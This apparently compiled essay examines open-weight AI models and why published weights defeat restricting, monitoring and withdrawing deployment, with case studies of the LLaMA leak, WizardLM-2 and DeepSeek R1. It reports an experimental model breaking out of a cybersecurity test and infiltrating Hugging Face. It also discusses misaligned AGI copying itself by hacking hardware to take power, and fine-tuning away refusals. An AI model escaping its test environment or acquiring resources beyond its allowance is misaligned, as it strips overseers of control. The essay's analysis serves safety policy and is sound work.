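# Open-weight AI models and the limits of constraining how AI is deployed

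## What open weights are and what constraining deployment requires

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through servers that the developer or a partner controls. Since 2023, companies in several countries have published the weights of capable language models, some not far behind the best closed models on sale.

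Publishing a model's weights affects AI safety because nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that are reliably aligned, meaning that they pursue only the goals their developers and users intend. One fallback is constrained deployment, which means running a system only in places, for users and with actions that someone has approved and can later disallow. This requires someone to keep control of the system, but everyone who downloads a published model controls their own copy.

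### Weights, and why "open source" is a loose name

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens until the predictions are good. The developer then has a set of files containing the weights. Anyone can download the model described in Arcee AI's *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). It has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for any one token. At two bytes per weight, the files total about 800 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive, though running the model takes a server.

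Some safeguards against harmful use are part of the weights, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, are separate programs on the developer's server and are not included in the download unless the developer adds them.

People often call open-weight models "open source", a term that Hall (2026) describes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* as an imprecise but evocative shorthand. Open-source software normally comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most published models do not meet that standard because their developers withhold the training code and data. Someone with only the weights can adapt a model but cannot reproduce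 it. Meta's licences for its Llama models also restrict what users may do.

The same report sets out a scale of access. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use. Next come models that people use through an app, then models that other software can query through an API (application programming interface), sometimes with the option of fine-tuning, which is extra training for a customer's own purpose. Models with downloadable weights follow, and at the open end the developer releases weights, data and code without restriction. Whether the weights can be downloaded matters most for control. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence rates the developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none" for open-weight and fully open models, and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary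 models.

People want open weights largely because the producer loses control over them. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and a researcher can study a model's internals, which an API does not allow. The UN panel counts the producer's inability to revoke access as an advantage. A government may want a model that no foreign company can switch off, but constraining deployment requires the company to keep that ability.

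### Ngo's four factors

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, asked what would decide whether humans stay in control if they build AGIs that are not fully aligned. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Ngo described to Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks. He named four factors:

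- the speed of AI development, and above all how long people have to react between human-level systems and far more capable ones;
- the transparency of AI systems, since people who can see a system planning something treacherous can shut it down in time;
- constrained deployment strategies;
- human political and economic coordination, which gets harder as more companies and governments take part.

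The worry behind the list is about power. Humans came to dominate the planet by coordinating on a large scale and inventing new technology. If misaligned AGIs are collectively much better at both than humans and aligned AGIs combined, Ngo expects them to amass resources, unless people constrain them strongly or they fail to coordinate. He considers this uncertain because the world is hard to take over, people in power usually act when they see their position eroding, and forecasts of large future developments have a poor record.

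Ngo illustrates the effect of constraints by imagining a modern human dropped into the stone age. This person would know far more than anyone else alive but still could not take over, because they could be in only one place at a time, would be slow to travel or send messages, could easily be injured, and would have no infrastructure to use. Software has none of these handicaps. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself by buying or hacking the hardware.

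Developers could deliberately constrain AGIs by running them on secure hardware and letting them take only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks this "seems significantly safer" but is also less likely in a competitive market. Based on trends in 2020, he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. Some control would still be possible if the assistant ran on a company's servers and the company could turn it off. Once the weights are published, the company can't turn off copies that other people run.

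### Why copies are cheap

Ngo's picture of thousands of duplicates depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate both amounts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with N weights performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process one token, or 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, a common approximation that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also uses.

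Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. (Arcee AI used 17 trillion for Trinity Large, so the figure is realistic.) If the developer then spends the same amount of computing on running the model, the number of tokens it can generate is

(6 × N × 15 trillion) ÷ (2 × N) = 45 trillion.

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. One copy running continuously at 50 tokens a second writes about 1.58 billion tokens in a year, so 45 trillion tokens is the yearly output of roughly 28,500 copies.

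The estimate is rough and probably overstates how much work the copies can do. Kaplan and colleagues leave out computation that grows with the amount of text the model has in view, which is small for short texts but considerable for an AI agent working through a long task. Chips also tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training. A model that reasons at length and writes a hundred times as many tokens per task completes a hundredth as many tasks. None of this changes the general picture, which the research group Epoch AI sums up as "train once, deploy many".

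A person who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its training. In this example, running one copy for a year takes about 1/28,500 of the computing that the developer had to buy.

### What restricting, watching and withdrawing require

A company that serves a model to customers can constrain its deployment through three controls: access restriction (choosing who may use the model and for what), monitoring (watching its use), and withdrawal (switching it off for one customer or for everybody). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that many existing safety protocols assume the developer can do all three.

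*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the controls, and argues that AI companies should prepare for dangers that surface only after launch. A company can bar some users or limit access to a named list. It can cap the number of prompts, filter outputs, stop the model from using outside tools or setting itself new tasks, forbid high-stakes applications, or pull the model from the market. The proposals cover only models behind an interface such as an API. The paper describes the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models.

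Restricting access to a model requires someone to control every request and know who is making it. Closed developers already find it difficult to know who is making requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but may not know who is using an app that a customer has built on the model. Once the weights are published, requests no longer have to go through the developer at all. Tse and colleagues stress that a release reaches ordinary users and well-funded teams at the same time, and that a skilled team can remove the model's refusals and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so themselves.

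Monitoring requires someone to collect and read logs of what people asked and what the model did. These logs are created on the machine that runs the model, so when users self-host, meaning they run the model on hardware they own or rent, the logs belong to them. Developers can ship monitoring tools with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. As weaker substitutes, developers can plant identifying marks in a model, watch the modified versions that people post publicly, or infer likely abuse from what they see on comparable closed systems. Tse and colleagues judge that this can reveal kinds of misuse but still leaves a gap in monitoring.

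Withdrawal is the most demanding, because someone with authority must be able to delete every copy or cut its power. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company could not have rolled back in the same way and which people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already noted that there is no "undo" function. Developers also can't ensure that every copy is repaired, because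 each user decides whether to install a fix.

Keeping the weights closed makes the three controls possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them well. Thieves may steal the weights, and a partner company that holds a copy may be slow to act. Shutting down a popular model also breaks the products customers have built on it and sends those customers to competitors. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone depended on either.

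### The argument and its weak points

With these pieces in place, the case that open weights defeat constrained deployment runs as follows:

1. Misaligned AI systems that are more capable than the humans and aligned systems around them would gain power unless someone constrained them.
2. Constraining them requires someone able to restrict, watch and stop every copy.
3. Publishing a model's weights removes that ability.
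4. Developers will publish the weights of models capable enough to matter before other defences are ready.

If all four hold, constrained deployment cannot be relied on to keep such systems from gaining power.

Premise 1 is Ngo's claim, and his doubts about it apply here too. Readers who expect alignment to be easy, or takeover to be nearly impossible, will reject this premise.

Premise 2 is stronger than Ngo's reasoning strictly supports. He compares the total of all misaligned systems with the total of all humans and aligned systems. On that view, the world could tolerate some stray copies of a weak model while defenders run many copies of a better one. The word "every" is justified only if one copy could acquire the hardware to become many. Premise 3 follows almost from the definition of an open-weight model. The largest models are a partial exception because they need large servers, whose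 owners might refuse to run them.

Premise 4 is a forecast, and the main counterargument is that open models trail closed ones. Most estimates put the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it at under a year. If the lag is long enough, developers and governments first meet each new danger in a system that they can still switch off, and they can use the interval to prepare. The time they need depends on the defence. A company can often patch a flaw in its software within weeks, but nobody can say how long it would take to develop a dependable method of alignment.

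Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, accepts something like premise 4 but draws a different lesson from it. He doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. His argument is against relying on constraint, and a supporter of the four premises could agree with much of it.

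### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model that follows instructions, while misbehaviour is harm that a misaligned model does without anyone asking for it. The argument above concerns both, although premise 1 as written is about misbehaviour and most of the evidence on open models concerns misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

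There is much less evidence that open release worsens misbehaviour by the models themselves. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights aggravates it, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. One of the clearest recent cases of misbehaviour involved a closed model. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. According to Hall, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

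The lack of evidence deserves some weight, but not a great deal. Only an open model both capable and misaligned enough to get out of hand could supply any, and publication removes the monitoring that would reveal such a case. There are also reasons to expect a difference. Unlike misuse, which requires someone with bad intentions, misalignment comes with the weights and reaches careful users too. Ngo told Filan that if the first system is not aligned, its copies will not be either. A closed system trying to copy itself beyond its developer's reach would have to steal its own weights, while a published one would need only the hardware. However, outsiders who hold the weights can look for misalignment that the developer missed. Differently modified copies might also fail to coordinate, which is one of the conditions under which Ngo expects humans to keep control.

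Cases of misuse can therefore support only part of the argument. When criminals run a stripped model and nobody can stop them, that is evidence for premise 3 whatever the model's goals, because the missing controls are the same ones needed for a misaligned system. It is not evidence for or against premise 1, which concerns what a system would do without being told to.

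## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the attempts to take models back

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta sent the weights to people it had approved rather than offering the models through an API. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply, Meta would decide case by case, and the licence barred commercial use to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta wanted outsiders to have the models because few researchers could afford to train or run large ones, and it thought this was holding back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. According to The New York Times (2023), 4,000 researchers outside the company received the model, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests.

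Under this arrangement, Meta could restrict who got the model but could not monitor its use or withdraw it. Once Meta had approved people, it depended on every one of them to keep the files private.

Meta's vetting could prevent a leak only if all 4,000 recipients kept the files private. Suppose each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. The chance that nobody did would be about 2%. Even if each person's chance were one in ten thousand, a leak would still happen about a third of the time. To keep the overall risk below 5%, each person's chance would have to be less than about one in 78,000. Real people are not equally careless, and Meta may not have approved all 4,000 before the leak, but vetting still gets weaker as the list gets longer because each new recipient adds another chance of a leak.

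### How the weights got out

The arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* recounts. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so that no central server exists for anyone to shut down. One person even filed a request on Facebook's own GitHub page asking the company to add the link. (GitHub is a site where programmers publish code.)

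The AI researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn, gave a first-hand account in *llama-dl*, a GitHub repository that offered a faster download. The leaker had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them, and it still worked. Meta shut the link off a couple of hours after Presser publicised it, and Presser switched to a mirror, a copy of the files on another server. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes and took Presser 98 minutes to download.

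A personal link can tell a company who leaked its files. It can't bring the files back.

Hardware was a weaker barrier than it first seemed. Presser remarked that hardly anyone had been able to try the largest model, mostly because they lacked a machine with eight A100s, high-end AI chips at the time. By 5 March a user had reported running it on one A100, rented for $1.50 an hour. The user had stored each weight in one byte instead of two, a technique called quantization, so the 65 billion weights took up about 65 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory.

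### What Meta's takedown requests achieved

Meta did not deny the leak. In the Vice article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also began sending copyright complaints to the sites where people were sharing the model.

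The best-documented complaint is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March. It named Presser's repository and claimed that most of its forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

The 403 repositories that GitHub removed contained a short script that downloaded the weights from somewhere else. GitHub could not remove the BitTorrent copies, and Presser had already predicted that the torrent "isn't going anywhere". The text of the deleted repository also survives on another server.

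The complaints mostly affected people who were inclined to obey them. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

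### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak and had apparently made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They also objected that LLaMA did things other models refused to do. Asked for a note from someone posing as a person's son and begging for money, ChatGPT declined and LLaMA wrote it. (Trained-in refusals would have helped only for as long as users left them in place.)

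The senators accepted that having the full model allows research that closed systems do not readily permit, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. They asked Meta to answer by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it was tracking the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or in a sandbox, a confined environment that Meta would run itself. This was probably the most useful question in the letter, because an API would have kept all three controls in Meta's hands, though it would have prevented some of the research that the release was for. The leak is therefore evidence against giving weights to a long list of approved people, but it is not much evidence for or against restricting who may use a model that stays on its developer's servers.

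Meta replied publicly in meetings and interviews. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but told staff that the company remained committed to open science. In July, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Oremus and Nix (2023), for *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, that Meta "obviously" had not meant the whole model to become public, but that the experiments prompted by the leak should give people confidence in open innovation. He thought it was misguided to restrict access to models, but in an interview carried by WFAE (2023) he acknowledged that AI systems might one day be powerful enough to require it. He said current systems fell far short of that.

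By then Meta had given up vetting. On 18 July it published Llama 2, with weights that people could download free for research or business. In its announcement, Meta (2023) wrote "we believe it's safer", arguing that many outside developers would test the model and find problems quickly. Meta had also prepared more this time. Its staff and outside contractors had attacked the conversational versions with hostile prompts, and the company had used the results in further training and published an acceptable use policy. Outside testing does find flaws, but nobody who had downloaded the weights had to install the fixes.

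Meta released both open and proprietary models in the year to August 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

A week after Llama 2 appeared, Blumenthal raised both releases at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told him that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that the law force companies to recall AI systems that break certain rules. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea but remembered from consumer cases that many people ignored product recalls.

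### WizardLM-2, a recall by the developer

Nine months later Microsoft tried to recall a model of its own. A team at Microsoft Research Asia had made WizardLM-2 8x22B by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* dates the announcement to Monday 15 April 2024, while The Information, a technology news site, dates the release to the next day. Microsoft took the model down within hours.

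The team gave the reason in a post of 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced. It apologised and said it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", namely toxicity testing. It added that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. Under that procedure, according to a report by The Information excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, and it tests whether the model will carry out harmful tasks such as producing violent or disturbing content.

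Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face and deleted the announcement. The old links led to error pages, as Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reported, and the team promised to run the toxicity test and release the model again. But several people had already downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, published the following week, described the model as already widespread and effectively impossible to remove.

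The hosting company OctoAI's response is more telling than the re-uploads. OctoAI had started serving WizardLM-2 to customers before Microsoft withdrew it. Afterwards, it kept the model available, labelled it experimental, ran its own toxicity test and published the results. Microsoft's rules gave its safety board the decision on whether the model was fit for use, but within days everyone who held a copy was making that decision separately.

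The stakes were low, because Microsoft had called the model untested rather than dangerous, and anyone could already download the Mixtral model it was built on. But the case is a clearer test than LLaMA's of whether a developer can withdraw a released model, because nobody leaked it and the developer tried to take it back the same day.

### Removing a page and removing copies

The two companies could deter casual users by removing a download page, but they could not remove copies that people already had. People can also trust that files from an official page are genuine, and the developer can post corrections there.

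Copies can replace much of what the page provided. Presser checked the files from the faster download with BitTorrent software, which accepts only data that exactly matches the original, and they passed. A user who gets weights from a stranger can run the same kind of check, so a mirror can be as good as the source.

A withdrawal can therefore work only if it comes before anyone willing to share the files has finished downloading them. At Presser's download speed, that left Meta about an hour and a half. A developer might withdraw an obscure model in time, but could hardly do so with one it had just advertised.

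Copyright gives developers a little control over model weights once they are public. It works on companies that can be found and have a reason to comply, such as GitHub, and it probably discouraged businesses from building products on the leaked LLaMA. A developer whose licence lets people share the files gives up even this limited control.

### The reply that nothing terrible happened

Defenders of open release can answer that no catastrophe followed the leak. Presser predicted this within days, pointing out that people had given similar warnings in 2019 about OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, and that four years later nobody worried about it. Presser was also unimpressed by LLaMA, whose second-largest model seemed not to know who *Star Trek*'s Captain Picard was. But Presser did not claim that weights would always be safe to share, and answered "No, but we're not there yet"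 to the stock question of whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements.

Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, gave VentureBeat a more careful version. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically bigger than models already publicly available. By June a laboratory backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published a better model, Falcon. Manning concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to how fast language models spread. In the terms of later debates, he was saying that its marginal risk, the risk it added to what people could already do, was small.

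For models of that strength, the reply holds up well. Amodei warned the Senate about open models but conceded at the same hearing that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". The record should also make people more skeptical that the next release will bring disaster. It is weaker evidence about ordinary harms such as fraud, spam and harassment, which the senators had mostly feared. Victims of fraud seldom learn which model wrote the message, and nobody has the logs needed to determine how much of it came from LLaMA.

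These cases were harmless because the models could do so little, which would not be true of stronger models. Neither company had regained control of its model. A more capable model would be just as easy to copy, and although it might need a bigger machine, people overcame the hardware barrier to running the largest LLaMA in about two days. Clegg, Presser and Amodei all accepted that open release would become unwise at some level of capability. They disagreed about how near that level was, and Amodei expected frontier models to pose serious biological risks within two or three years, by 2025 or 2026.

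A run of harmless releases is more reassuring if danger grows gradually, because weak models should then cause small harms first, giving people some warning and some time to adapt. But danger could also appear abruptly, for example once a model can take a user through the last difficult step of making a weapon. Every release before that point would then look harmless and give no warning. The LLaMA and WizardLM-2 cases can't show which of these is right, but they do show that developers have to judge the danger before publication, because if they discover a mistake afterwards, they can delete little more than their own page.

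## DeepSeek R1 and the reasons open models catch up or fall behind

The LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 were well behind the best closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to the best model OpenAI had on sale. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, only four months earlier, on 12 September 2024. Investors had not expected a Chinese start-up to follow so quickly, and the chip company Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value of any company in US history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

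Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared the model with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
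| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was far behind on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. It also could not rule out that R1's training data contained reworded test questions.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) rated R1 less favourably. It combined several tests into one scale, on which the best model of the period scores 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed that gap in May 2025. DeepSeek therefore took between four and eight and a half months to match o1, depending on how strictly "match" is defined.

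### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. V3-Base wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code. Each answer got a score:

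(its reward − the average reward of the 16) ÷ the standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Training made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions have to be hard, but not so hard that the model always fails.

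At this stage DeepSeek gave the model no examples of human reasoning. Its average score on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began checking its own work, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often.

This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and did four things:

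1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable worked examples.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct worked answers from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

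Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and as superior when a separate risk control system screens its use. Anyone who runs the weights without such a system gets the moderate level of safety.

### What the $294,000 covers

The famous $294,000 cost figure comes from a calculation that DeepSeek added to the paper in September 2025. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of chip time, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. The total was 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

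The $294,000 reported for training R1 leaves out salaries, DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model and, most importantly, the cost of the base model, V3-Base. DeepSeek spent roughly another $6 million on V3-Base, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* puts estimates anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The low figures probably count one successful training run, while the high ones count the hardware and research behind it.

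CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* repeats a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That figure should be compared with the cost of V3-Base, DeepSeek's foundation model, though people often compare it with the $294,000.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and the further training that turned it into R1, a rival to o1, cost about a twentieth as much as V3's reported training run. That low cost is worrying for anyone hoping to constrain deployment, because another skilled team could have done the same to a published base model without its developer's knowledge. Tests before release measure what a model can do at that time, and a few hundred thousand dollars of further training may change the results.

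### Shared methods, cheaper training and moving staff

OpenAI did not publish its method for o1. But Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on getting better answers by letting models compute for longer, and o1 then showed that the idea worked. They find the same pattern in each period since 2022: one laboratory jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it.

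DeepSeek published its training method for R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Published weights save even more effort than published papers. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama and later on each other's models. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this sharing to a study group. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, so publication narrows the gap only because the companies that are behind have more to learn from the papers.

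Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation than it used to. Training V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at 6 operations per weight per token and counting only the 37 billion weights used for each token. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would have needed eighteen times as many operations, though it would also have been a better model, so the true saving is smaller. DeepSeek's scoring method also saves computation, because the more usual method trains a second model of similar size to judge the first. Leading developers can use these savings too, and they have more chips, so greater efficiency helps followers match last year's best models much more than this year's.

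There is less evidence about staff movement. *DeepSeek-R1* lists at least five contributors who have since left the team, and Meta lost researchers to Mistral before Llama 2. People who leave take unpublished know-how with them, such as which experiments failed. This very likely matters, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1, using R1's set of 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the set totals about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of what DeepSeek used to train V3-Base. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a company could buy that much text from a competitor for about $43,000.

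In November 2024, two months after o1-preview appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using only about 5,000 of o1's answers to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives this example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Training a model on another model's answers is legal and common outside China too, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the purpose is to build a competitor.

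In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models. The advisory says they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some requests went through resellers that hide who the customer is, and others through premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared. When one route closed, software switched to another. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development.

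China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Chinese officials had been milder in private, telling their American counterparts at a meeting in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

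Whether distillation is fair is a separate question from how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The American claim that DeepSeek trained R1 by distilling other models is weak for the original version, released in January 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after that month and could have helped only with later versions. The list does not include o1. DeepSeek told the R1 paper's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but admitted that its web data contained a good deal of text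 from them. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the training method could work without such examples.

The case is stronger for some later models. The agencies say that Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites reports that Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude. It also cites a finding that, when using software tools, the earlier Kimi K2 resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than some Claude models resemble each other. The resemblance in behaviour is the better evidence, because a model can pick up another's name from text on the web.

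Distillation probably matters most for tasks whose results a program cannot check. In mathematics, rewarding correct answers was enough to bring R1-Zero most of the way to R1's performance. Guo and colleagues concede that their method struggles with tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker. For those tasks, a stronger model's answers are a convenient substitute. If this is right, distillation contributed little to R1 but may contribute much more to models that do long, open-ended office work.

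### Why developers give the weights away

Catching up produces open models only if the followers publish their weights. The founders of the Chinese companies have been fairly frank about why they do. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI said in March 2024 that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to publish it, and that companies that lag behind might publish theirs to cause disruption. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the following year, and Yang then called openness partly a belief and partly a strategy for attracting customers who build their own products on the model. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has put more emphasis on reputation, and described open source as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

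Alibaba has a plainer motive, because it sells computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to increase demand for AI and so for Alibaba's servers. He has also said that companies that sell only models struggle to make money from open source. Free models also hold down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

China's national interests also favor open models for now. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments pay between 20% and 50% of the cloud costs of training some models. Beijing also learned from R1's reception abroad that open models bring influence. Stanford HAI judges that government support has contributed substantially to Chinese models' success but is not the only cause, and warns that the support may not continue.

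Kotasthane and colleagues reject another theory, that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. They note that Alibaba has the most chips in China and has also been the most prolific publisher. Its example shows that a company may publish weights without a chip shortage, but a shortage could still influence a start-up's decision to publish.

### What holds followers back

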